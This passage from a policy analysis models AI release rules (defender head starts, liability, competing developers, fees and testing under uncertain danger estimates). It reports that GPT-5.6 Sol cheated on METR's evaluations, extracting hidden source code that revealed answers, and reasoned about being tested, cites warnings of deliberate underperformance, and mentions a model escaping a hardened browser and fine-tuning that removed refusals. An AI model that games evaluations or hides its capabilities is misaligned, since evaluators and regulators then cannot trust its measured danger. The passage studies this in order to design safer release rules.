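| Both sides have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both sides have Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Giving Mythos Preview to both sides makes both faster but doubles the attacker's lead, from about a week and a half to about three weeks. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead. The full game leads to the same conclusion. When both sides move from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent (from 0.27 to 0.34 on the paper's scale) and defenders' losses barely change. Giving defenders a 24-week head start brings the frequency back down to 0.27.

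The 24-week head start is the company's best choice in the main version of the game, which involves two flaws. With one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues also varied the estimated success rates at random, and giving some head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on which pair of successive models they compared.

The length of the head start deserves much less trust than the direction. Landolt and colleagues did not measure the weekly success rates. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play a panel of five experts and estimate the rates from published benchmarks. They also had no data on what delay costs a company, so they picked a value from the range in which the choice of a head start is not trivial. Commey's substitution model, which makes different assumptions, put the best head start at 1.72 years, which is longer than the 48 weeks that Landolt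 and colleagues' game lasts.

The game also assumes that attackers stay locked out for the whole period. CSIS's *Who Pays?* mentions reports of unauthorised use of Mythos despite tight access restrictions, and notes that rival and Chinese models can also pose a threat. A leak is worst for the defenders who were not given access, whom the game omits because it has only one defender. By the estimates above, they would need 13.2 weeks to ship a repair with the older model, against attackers who need 7.1 weeks with the new one. This group can be large. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), an empirical study of Project Glasswing, notes that other companies and independent bug bounty researchers had considerably weaker tools.

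In the game, everyone knows how capable both AI models are, and each side can see the other's progress. Landolt and colleagues argue that this makes defenders look stronger than they are but doesn't affect the case for a head start. That is plausible as long as the company chooses how long the head start lasts. If a regulator chose and only the company knew how large the jump in capability was, the company could shorten the head start by understating the jump, because larger jumps call for longer head starts.

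The game also makes the generous assumption that the company counts defenders' losses in full. The 24-week head start reduces those losses by 3.48 and costs the company 1.2. A company that counted only a quarter of defenders' losses would value the reduction at 0.87 and prefer immediate release to a 24-week wait, though it might still choose a shorter wait. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that the company's choice can fall short of the social optimum, but leave the remedy to future work.

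### Combining the head start with liability

Defenders also need a reason to use their head start well. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) studies a bank and an attacker who both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to break in. Exclusive access gives the bank time, and liability for the harm from a breach determines how hard it works. This liability falls on the bank, not on the AI developer.

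Full liability is not always best, even with a head start. A bank that faces heavier liability searches harder, but the attacker anticipates the repairs and hurries to strike before they are finished. Suppose the bank spends an extra 4, which would reduce expected harm by 5 if the attacker did not react. If the attacker's haste cuts that reduction to 3, the extra spending exceeds the harm it prevents. A longer head start weakens this effect because the bank can do more of the work before the attacker gets access. Gans finds that the optimal level of liability rises or stays the same as the head start lengthens, and that full liability is optimal if the head start is long enough.

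Waiting also means that everyone else goes without the model. Depending on how much they lose, the best combination may involve withholding the model, staging its release or releasing it immediately. The more valuable wide access is, the stronger the case can be for both a shorter wait and weaker liability. If AI makes both sides better at searching, staged access is best in more situations, but the wait need not be longer, presumably because the bank also finishes its repairs sooner. These results apply when the bank's software starts with few flaws.

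To choose the best combination, a policymaker has to know how much the AI model helps each side, which the developer knows best. Making the developer liable as well could lead it to reveal this through its choices. In the running example, suppose a head start for defenders prevents 60% of the harm but reduces everyone's benefit, including the developer's, by a fifth. Society then gains 30 − 100θ from immediate release and 24 − 40θ from staged release, so immediate release is best when θ is below 0.10, staged release when it is between 0.10 and 0.60, and no release when it is above 0.60. A developer with χ = 2/3 gains two thirds of these amounts, so it makes the same choices without telling anyone what θ is. The average value to society is 7.5, compared with 4.5 when the only options are immediate release and withholding.

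With χ = 0.25, the developer still stages the release of its more dangerous models, but only those with a danger of about 0.27 or more, and it no longer withholds any. The average value is about 3.5, compared with −8 under discretion without the staged option. This improvement depends on the head start preventing as large a share of the harm from the most dangerous models as from the others.

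## Several developers with separate information

So far, the example has had one developer. When several companies hold equivalent models, the public gets access as soon as one company releases its model, so the outcome depends on the company most willing to release.

### One release is enough

Suppose that five developers hold models with the same danger level, and that a single release does all the harm, as it might if one of them published its weights. All five care only about the common good and apply the social cutoff of 0.30, but they don't know θ exactly. Each makes its own estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If θ is really about 0.43, each has a 10% chance of estimating it below 0.30 and releasing by mistake. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N developers does so is

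1 − (1 − 0.10)^N,

which is 41% for five developers and 65% for ten.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins and pays too much. The problem can arise even if no developer is selfish and developers aren't too optimistic on average. Their errors don't cancel out, because one overoptimistic developer can release a dangerous model alone, while one overcautious developer can't stop the others from releasing a safe one.

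A developer's decision to release makes a difference only if all the others have decided to withhold, and their decisions are evidence that its own estimate is too low. It should therefore use a stricter cutoff than it would alone. In the example, the lowest of five estimates is on average 0.116 below the true danger level. If every developer uses a cutoff of 0.30, the group in effect applies one of about 0.416. To bring the group back to 0.30, each developer must use

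0.30 − 0.116 = 0.184.

| Number of developers | Average value if each uses 0.30 | Best cutoff for each | Average value at that cutoff | Average value if they pool their estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.30 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.24 | 4.16 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 3.60 | 0.18 | 4.28 | 4.40 |
| 10 | 3.14 | 0.15 | 4.33 | 4.45 |

Five developers with the right cutoffs do better than one because they have more information between them. But each has to know how many others hold a similar model, and companies keep unreleased models secret.

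### Deferring to the group

Developers could also share their data or hold a vote. A majority vote among the five is worth 4.36, nearly as much as pooling their estimates. Voters may keep their own opinion as long as they abide by the result, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". American microbiologists set a precedent in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until they settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

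Deciding who should vote is harder. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to carry out a project only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among frontier AI companies would leave out everyone who considered such models too dangerous to build. National law can replace a vote within one country, but developers in the most permissive country may then release models that other countries forbid.

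The calculation changes if developers make the same mistakes, which is likely when they use similar tests and hire the same outside evaluators. If their errors are identical, the chance of a wrong release stays at 10% however many developers there are, and nobody needs a stricter cutoff. Pooling estimates doesn't help in that case, so the value stays at 4.00. If half the variance of the errors is common to all five developers, the best cutoff for each is about 0.22, and pooling gives a value of 4.20. Agreement among five companies is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if their errors were independent.

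Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people who defied the majority, and that their principle might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers. But they suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that other pressures to conform may once have kept unilateral action too rare. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses their concession to argue against them. This historical argument seems weak for published weights, since nobody can reverse a mistaken release.

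The curse also does less harm than self-interest in this example. With five well-meaning developers, the curse lowers the value from 4.00 to 3.60, while one developer applying its own cutoff of 0.80 lowers it to −8.

### What competition does to advice

In the model in *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024), a regulator learns less when there are more firms to ask. The regulator decides whether to allow a new technology. An incumbent that dominates the existing market and several entrants have each developed a product that uses the technology. If the regulator allows it, the firm with the best product takes the whole market. The firms know how good all the products are, but the regulator knows only how likely each level of quality is. The regulator suffers an extra loss if the winning product is so poor that it harms society. The firms can make recommendations but can't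 prove anything.

An entrant earns nothing at present, so it recommends approval whenever its product would win, even if the product is harmful. The regulator can learn from this advice who would win, but not whether the product is good. The incumbent has existing profits to lose, so it recommends approval only if its new product would win and also be better than its old one. The regulator can therefore trust the incumbent's recommendation. However, the incumbent keeps quiet about good products that would help a rival replace it.

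Suppose each firm's new product has an even chance of being better than the incumbent's old one.

| Number of firms | Chance that the best new product beats the old one | Chance that the incumbent recommends approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

If the regulator refuses by default, it approves only when the incumbent recommends approval. Approval therefore becomes less likely as the number of firms grows, even though the technology becomes more promising. With enough firms, the regulator may switch to approving by default. It then refuses only if no firm asks for approval, and more entrants make the regulator less likely to hear about a harmful product. A regulator that cares above all about avoiding harm never switches to approval by default.

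Callander and Li examine three changes that reduce the problem. In one, the regulator gives the incumbent a temporary monopoly on the new technology. An incumbent that expects to lose to a rival afterwards then compares higher profit during the monopoly with keeping its old profit permanently. If it values each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's, it will recommend the new product under a ten-year monopoly if that product earns at least 1.54 times as much as the old one. Under a five-year monopoly, the new product has to earn at least 2.44 times as much.

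Another option is to open the existing market to entrants, because whichever firm wins that market has something to lose, which makes its advice credible. The regulator can also let the incumbent buy the entrant with the best product and then recommend that product for approval. In the model, the entrant sells for nothing because it can't persuade the regulator on its own, so entrants would have little reason to innovate.

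### How far this applies to AI

Callander and Li give AI as a main example, but their result depends on how they expect firms to behave. They select what they call a regular equilibrium, in which each firm recommends whatever earns it the most and stays silent if it has nothing to gain. The model has other equilibria, including one in which all firms tell the truth. They also exclude hard evidence and innovations that small experiments or liability can control. AI developers can often show test results, so the model applies best to questions that no test can settle, such as whether much more capable systems would escape human control.

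A more serious difficulty is that the regulator can trust the incumbent only because a harmful product is also a poor one that earns little. In AI, the skills that make a model dangerous may also make it profitable. An incumbent whose new model excels at programming and at breaking into computers would recommend approval, and the regulator would be wrong to trust it.

The regulator in the model also decides on a technology for everyone, whereas a release threshold applies to one AI model at a time. When one company applies, its competitors gain if the regulator refuses. Several companies earn money from existing AI models, so there is no single incumbent. The result fits better when a government decides whether to allow a whole class of AI models, such as those that can attack networks without human help. Even then, a regulator should ask what each adviser would earn if the class were refused.

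### Releasing before a rival

A developer that would prefer to wait may release early because it fears that a rival will. Suppose two developers each have a model at 0.50 and could reduce its danger to 0.20 by working on safeguards for a few more months. The delay lowers total profit from 20 to 18. Each developer bears a quarter of the harm from its own sales. If a single developer had the whole market, it would gain 7.5 by releasing now and 13 by waiting, so it would wait.

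With two developers, the one that releases first gets a larger share of the market. If they release at the same time, they split it equally.

| Share of the first to release | Both wait | Release now while the rival waits | Wait while the rival releases now | Both release now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.5 | 5.25 | 3.9 | 3.75 |
| 80% | 6.5 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 3.75 |
| 90% | 6.5 | 6.75 | 1.3 | 3.75 |

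If the first to release gets 70%, each developer waits, whatever the other does. At 80%, a developer waits only if it is at least 70% sure that its rival will too, so a credible announcement could be enough to keep both from releasing. At 90%, each developer gains by releasing now, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both waited, so only an enforced rule can make them wait. Anthropic's current policy, which makes its promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing, could help in the 80% case but not at 90%.

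*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) lets firms choose any release date. Their models become better and safer with time, and the first firm to release gets 70% of the market. With Qi's illustrative numbers, a firm without a rival would release at time 2.40, slightly before the best date for society, 2.64. A firm that fears a rival would release at 0.38, because at that point 70% of the market with a poor model is worth as much to it as 30% of the market with a good model later. With three firms, the two followers split the remaining 30%, and Qi's formula gives a release date of about 0.17.

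Qi's paper is a preliminary draft that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its conclusions don't follow from the payoffs it assumes. Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38, but a firm that did so would earn about 0.15, compared with 0.21 if it let its rival go first and waited until 2.40. The same mistake weakens Qi's prediction that releases cluster. Qi cites in support of this prediction the frontier models that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released within two weeks in November 2025.

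A fixed, compulsory wait between submitting a model and releasing it delays all payoffs equally, so it gives firms no reason to submit earlier. Qi concludes that it does, and that models get worse as a result. Qi's case for a minimum safety standard is sound, because if nobody may release before 2.64, nobody can gain by going first. But Qi assumes that the regulator can see how safe a model is, and that better models are safer, which is doubtful for models with dangerous skills.

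A race may also leave developers knowing less. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) studies two players who can each gather evidence privately before taking a risky action. If they start out fairly optimistic, the fear that the other will act first leads them to gather less evidence and act sooner. AI developers in this position would test less and estimate θ less accurately.

### How soon others follow

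The leading AI companies are often only months apart. The Epoch AI review discussed earlier implies a gap of roughly four months between Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos Preview within a year.

Open-weight models are somewhat further behind. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives a lag of 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models, but relies on studies from 2024 and 2025. For cyber skills, Britain's AI Security Institute found a shorter lag of four to seven months, as mentioned earlier. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge in August 2025. Open models from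 the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. A small difference on one test doesn't show that the models are equally dangerous, but a lag of several months seems a reasonable assumption for policy.

A head start helps defenders less when attackers can soon find a substitute. Commey derives the chance that defenders finish their protection first. If defenders have exclusive access for a year and need about five months on average, their chance is 69% when attackers need an average of 12 months to find a substitute, 55% when they need six and 38% when they need three.

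A developer that expects a rival to release an equivalent model also prevents less harm by withholding its own. For example, suppose releasing a model at 0.50 makes society worse off by 20. If a rival has a 70% chance of releasing its equivalent anyway, withholding prevents only 6 of that loss on average. If the two developers would split the market, the profit the developer gives up by withholding, after its share of the harm, falls only from 7.5 to about 4.9. Withholding therefore becomes harder to justify to shareholders.

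But holding back is still right for society. The social cutoff stays at 0.30 because the developer's choice changes nothing when the rival releases anyway, and in the other 30% of cases release does as much damage as before. If both developers release because each expects the other to, society loses 20, which it would have avoided if both had held back.

Regulators face a related problem if they judge each release only by the risk it adds beyond that of existing models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases can compound over successive releases. For example, three models that each add 25 to expected harm would all pass a limit of 30 per release, but together they add 75. These releases are acceptable only if each brings more than 25 in new benefits, and a model that resembles its predecessors probably brings less. A regulator that counts only the added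 harm should therefore count only the added benefit.

### Rivals as a check on one another

Competitors can also help a regulator discover the truth. In the honest equilibrium that Callander and Li set aside, all firms recommend what is best for society. With at least three firms, the regulator can identify and ignore a single firm that disagrees with the rest, so no firm gains by lying alone.

Callander and Li doubt that firms would behave this way, because some of them would be lobbying for a rival's benefit with nothing to gain themselves. AI developers with equivalent models have a further reason not to, because if θ is 0.50, they all profit from approval and would do better to understate the danger together. A regulator that suspects this will ignore their reports, even if the reports agree.

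Verifiable evidence makes such an agreement harder to keep. Suppose three developers with equivalent models would share the market equally, and the regulator pays any firm that proves the models too dangerous. Just above the social cutoff, release is worth 12.5 to the three together, or about 4.2 each. A reward slightly above 4.2 would lead one of them to show its test results, even though the regulator would then refuse that developer's model too. A single developer would need more than 12.5, while one of ten would need only a little more than 1.25. Competition thus makes proof cheaper for the regulator to obtain, although it makes unsupported advice less informative. The reward must depend on proof, because otherwise firms would also denounce safe models. The reward also works only if a rival has an equivalent model or can test the applicant's, and the leading company may have no such rival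 for several months.

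## How the rules perform as information changes

The calculations so far mostly assume that the developer knows θ. Real developers have only estimates, and recent attempts to measure what models can do, or how much they help people do harm, have produced very wide ranges. A developer that knows no more than the regulator responds differently to tests, fees and thresholds, and some rules that work well with an informed developer then fail.

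### How uncertain danger estimates are

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how the evaluators count attempts that involve cheating.

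| How cheating attempts count | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

If a safety framework set a limit at 40 hours, the model would fall well below it under the first method and above it under the other two. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, although METR reports that the company's review did not change any.

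The uncertainty in these estimates seems to be growing. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350. The top of that range is about 5 times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top is 8 times the bottom with the usual method and nearly 900 times if the cheating attempts are left out.

A time horizon measures only capability. Estimating harm also requires finding out what people can do with the model, and the best public experiment on this in biology was nearly as inconclusive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests,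 and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and the group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced people's chances.

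So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would finish with AI and 12% without it, so they misjudged both how hard the work was and how much AI would help. Strong scores on written biology tests had also suggested a larger effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

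The trial doesn't show how much harm AI could do at worst, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The tasks were easier than a real project because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but the participants were also novices using models that are now more than a year old.

In the running example, the interval is compatible with both a model that society should release and one that it should clearly withhold. Suppose that harm is proportional to the added chance of success, and that a 1.42-fold increase corresponds to θ = 0.20. A 2.62-fold increase then corresponds to θ = 0.77, and the bottom of the interval corresponds to no harm.

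OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case directly before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero. Then they trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

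In biology, the altered model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High level, by one point on one internal test and did worse on the other three. The two scored about the same on a set of outside tests. The hacking version gained little from the extra training, still scored below o3, and solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. In biology, gpt-oss was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models, and this comparison may exaggerate its lead because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same training.

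The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model had not reached the High level. The laboratory trial later provided some indirect support, since its participants could use o3 and other leading models without filters but showed little measurable gain.

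Even so, the "worst case" was only the most dangerous model that one team produced. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better training data and tools might have made the model more dangerous, that most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for the real activity, and that some results were too noisy to rank the models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after deployment, which is a particular problem for open weights because nobody can recall them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, add that OpenAI judged the release by its own standards without outside oversight. But they point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without publishing a comparable evaluation.

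Models may also behave differently when tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation, and *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns that an advanced model might deliberately underperform to hide what it can do.

Estimates of the most extreme risks are even vaguer. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters in which the 75th percentile estimate of such risks from AI was about 100 times the 25th.

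A wide range means the developer may have little private knowledge for a rule to draw out. It does not by itself justify a stricter cutoff in the running example, because θ is already an average over the possible outcomes.

### Fees and uninformed developers

At the opposite extreme from the earlier sections, the developer knows only that θ is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. It expects a danger level of 0.50 and a gain of 20 − 12.5 = 7.5 from release, so if it has discretion, it releases every model. The average value to society is then −20, compared with −8 for an informed developer.

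Now suppose that a developer must pass the outside test described earlier, which 90% of models below 0.30 pass and 90% of those above 0.30 fail. The safe models that pass are again worth 4.05. But the uninformed developer also submits models above 0.80, because it can't recognise them. Releasing every model above 0.30 would cost society 24.5, and a tenth of them pass, so the value of the test is

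4.05 − 2.45 = 1.60.

With an informed developer the same free test was worth 2.80. About one in five of the models that pass is now above 0.30.

A fee raised that 2.80 to 4.05 because developers with dangerous models expected to fail and stayed away. An uninformed developer has no such expectation. Before the fee, it expects to gain

0.27 × 16.25 + 0.07 × 3.75 = 4.65,

where 0.27 and 0.07 are the shares of all models that pass from below and above 0.30, and 16.25 and 3.75 are the developer's average gains from releasing them. If the fee is below 4.65 it submits every model, and if the fee is above 4.65 it submits none. The first case is worth 1.60 to society, as without a fee, and the second is worth zero, as under a ban.

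The test's accuracy therefore matters much more when the developer is uninformed. If the test catches only 80% of dangerous models, its value with an uninformed developer is 4.05 − 4.90 = −0.85, which is worse than a ban. With an informed developer, it is worth 1.55 without a fee and 4.05 with a suitable one. In this example, a free test is better than a ban only if it wrongly passes fewer than about 17% of dangerous models when the developer is uninformed, or fewer than about 32% when the developer is informed.

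A regulator may not know whether a developer knows how dangerous its model is. If informed and uninformed developers are equally likely, the regulator can compare a fee of 3 with a fee of 5. An informed developer with a safe model and an uninformed developer will both pay 3, but the uninformed developer will not pay 5.

| Test | Average value with a fee of 3 | Average value with a fee of 5 |
|---|---|---|
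| Catches 90% of dangerous models | 2.83 | 2.03 |
| Catches 80% of dangerous models | 1.60 | 2.03 |

With the more accurate test, the lower fee is better because the uninformed developer's applications are worth having. With the less accurate test, it is better to keep that developer away. Koh and Sanguanmoo set the entry fee in their sandbox at the most that a developer would pay if it expected to learn nothing, so any developer that does expect to learn is also willing to enter.

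If the money pays for testing instead of going to the treasury, testing is also more wasteful when the developer is uninformed. A testing cost of 1 lowers the average value by only 0.30 with an informed developer, but by 1 with an uninformed developer, who submits every model. In the uninformed case, even the better test is worth running only if it costs less than 1.60.

Developers probably know more about some dangers than others. OpenAI could watch Astra break out of a hardened browser, so it had good evidence of that skill, but less about the harm that would follow. In biology, nobody can ethically run the harmful experiment, and even the harmless version took eight weeks and produced unclear results. Fees are therefore likely to screen developers better for cyber risks than for biological ones, where the regulator has to rely more on the test.

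### When it pays not to test

A developer may also choose to remain uninformed. Suppose the uninformed developer can learn θ exactly from a free test, and that the regulator always finds out whether the developer ran the test and what the result was. Under a natural threshold rule, the developer must withhold any model whose θ is shown by the test to be above 0.30. The developer then compares testing with not testing.

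| Rule | Developer's expected gain if it tests | Developer's expected gain if it doesn't | Average value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 8 | 7.5 | −8 |
| Threshold applies only if a test shows danger | 4.9 | 7.5 | −20 |
| Untested models count as above the threshold | 4.9 | 0 | 4.5 |

With no threshold, the developer tests to avoid releasing models above 0.80. Under the second rule, a test might also block a model that would have been profitable, so the developer stops testing and releases everything. The rule therefore does more damage than having no rule. If the rule instead treats untested models as dangerous, the developer chooses to test, and society gets the full benefit of the social cutoff.

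*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) reports a similar result for product quality, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if the law requires disclosure. As explained earlier, this is because when everyone obeys a disclosure law, buyers assume that a silent seller isn't hiding a bad result. The second rule in the table likewise makes it safe for the developer not to know how dangerous its model is.

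Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, extend the argument to tests that cost money. In their model, mandatory disclosure makes better use of what firms know, but firms learn less because they can no longer keep quiet about bad results. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can therefore be better for society. This is a good objection to laws that only require companies to publish any results they have. It is weaker against a law that also requires the tests, though Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to say how much testing each firm should do.

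Developers can also avoid creating a record of dangers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put them in writing. Unless companies are required to keep records that outsiders can examine, a company that investigates carefully may only be producing evidence for a future lawsuit.

Treating untested models as above the threshold has support in the theory of delegation. Dezső Szalay showed in 2005 that banning the safe choice an uninformed agent would make can push the agent to find out which of the other choices is best, a result discussed in *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022). Here the banned choice is releasing an untested model, which is safe only for the developer. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) shows that Szalay's result depends on special conditions, including that the principal knows how the agent can acquire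 information and that the agent has a whole range of actions to choose from. The AI rule requires weaker conditions because the regulator can see whether a developer has a test result. The rule bans release only for developers without one, so a good result keeps its full value.

Companies sometimes follow such a rule in practice, as OpenAI did when it tightened controls on Astra without waiting for proof that the model had reached the Critical level. Such a rule puts the burden on the developer to show that the model is below the threshold, although OpenAI could still decide what evidence was enough.

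The regulator could instead charge for releasing an untested model. If secret testing were impossible, any charge above 2.6 (7.5 minus 4.9) would make the developer test. But software is easy to test in secret, so the developer could show the result if it was below 0.30 and otherwise claim to have no result. With a charge of 3, it would release models up to 0.68, for an average value of −2.7. Counting every unproven model as dangerous still works, because the developer gains nothing by hiding a bad result.

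Secret testing can leave outsiders better off. Under the second rule in the table, a developer that can test secretly does so, releases models up to 0.80 and hides the bad results. The value is −8, which is better than −20. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) reaches a related conclusion in a more general model, where a party that gathers evidence to persuade others would like to commit to gathering none. If outsiders can't see whether it gathers evidence, it gives in to the temptation to do so, and the outsiders benefit. A company's claim that it never tested for a danger therefore deserves little trust if the test is cheap and the company would have wanted to know the result.

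A developer that must show a test result can still choose an easy test. If the regulator approves any model whose expected benefit, given the test result, is at least equal to its expected harm, the developer would choose a pass-fail test with a pass mark of 0.60. Models that pass have an average danger of 0.30, so the regulator is just willing to approve them, but society gains nothing on average. A regulator that insisted on a pass mark of 0.30 would gain 4.5. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, study sellers that don't know their own quality. They find that simple pass-fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test, and that a higher standard can improve decisions and reduce wasteful testing.

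Liability gives the developer a stronger reason to test. A developer that bears two thirds of the harm expects to lose about 13 by releasing an untested model, so without a test it would withhold everything. If it knows θ, it can release only the models below 0.30 and gain 3 on average. It will pay up to 3 for a test, compared with 0.5 when it has discretion and bears a quarter of the harm. The information is worth 4.5 to society, so the developer would still skip some worthwhile tests.

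### When better information does harm

More testing would seem to be good for everybody, but if only the developer sees the result, it can make society worse off. Suppose that release is worth only 20 to society, all of it the developer's profit, and that the developer bears a share χ = 4/9 of the harm. The social cutoff is then 0.20. A developer that knows nothing expects to bear a harm of 22 for a profit of 20, so it withholds every model and the value is zero. A developer that knows θ releases every model below

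20 / (100 × 4/9) = 0.45.

The average value is 20 × 0.45 − 50 × 0.45² = −1.1. With the information, society gains from the models below 0.20 but loses more from those between 0.20 and 0.45.

Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, studies decisions that a principal delegates to an agent who has private information and different preferences. One of Xu's examples is a child protection service in Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment and a social worker often makes the final decision. The social worker knows things that the algorithm doesn't, but may investigate too little because investigating is a burden. Xu proves that delegating can become less valuable as the agent becomes better informed. This happens when the principal, knowing only what is public, prefers the option that the agent likes less. AI release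 meets this condition, because society would withhold a model whose danger it doesn't know, and the developer is more inclined to release.

In Xu's model, which has two states and two actions, handing the decision to the agent is strictly better only if the principal would agree with the agent's choice after both good and bad news. How much the agent learns therefore matters less than whether the news leads to choices both sides support.

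| What the developer alone learns | Models it releases | Average value to society |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 0 |
| Whether θ is below 0.50 | below 0.50 | −2.5 |
| The exact value of θ | below 0.45 | −1.1 |
| Whether θ is below 0.20 | below 0.20 | 2 |

A developer that learns only that its model is below 0.50 estimates the danger at 0.25 and releases it, although society would not. If it learns only whether the model is below 0.20, it always makes the right choice, because models above that level have an average danger of 0.60 and it would rather withhold them. Xu similarly finds that the most informative algorithm may not be the best. An outside tester could in principle lead developers to the right choice by telling them only whether their models had passed. This seems unlikely to work for AI companies, which can run their own tests and would have good reason to.

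Changing what happens after the test makes more sense than keeping developers ignorant. If a regulator sees the same result and can block release, the value is also 2. Making the developer bear all the harm would give the same value, because the developer already receives the whole benefit.

More information can also cause trouble when someone has to pay for the research. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li 2026) studies a funder who pays a researcher to work on a project that may be hopeless. If promising findings become more likely, working without one is stronger evidence that the project is hopeless, so the researcher may need higher rewards to keep going. The funder may respond by ending the research earlier, and both can end up worse off. The paper is more about motivating effort than releasing a finished model, but governments that pay outside researchers to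 look for dangers may face a similar problem.

### The rules compared

The table uses the original numbers again, so the benefit to society is 30 and the developer bears a quarter of the harm. Fees go to the treasury and don't count as a loss.

| Rule | Informed developer, 90% test | Uninformed developer, 90% test | Informed developer, 80% test | Uninformed developer, 80% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
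| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discretion | −8 | −20 | −8 | −20 |
| Free test | 2.80 | 1.60 | 1.55 | −0.85 |
| Test with a fee of 3 | 4.05 | 1.60 | 4.05 | −0.85 |
| Test with a fee of 5 | 4.05 | 0 | 4.05 | 0 |

A ban again compares less well when dangerous models are rarer. If danger levels are spread evenly between 0 and 0.50, discretion is worth 5 with either kind of developer. The free 90% test is worth 7.7 and the 80% test is worth 7.3, so even the less accurate test is now far better than a ban. The −0.85 therefore doesn't mean that a test with a 20% error rate is useless in general.

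The result about fees holds for other numbers too. A developer that knows nothing specific about any of its models expects the same gain from submitting each one, so no fee can make it submit only the safe ones. A fee screens developers only to the extent that they have private knowledge.

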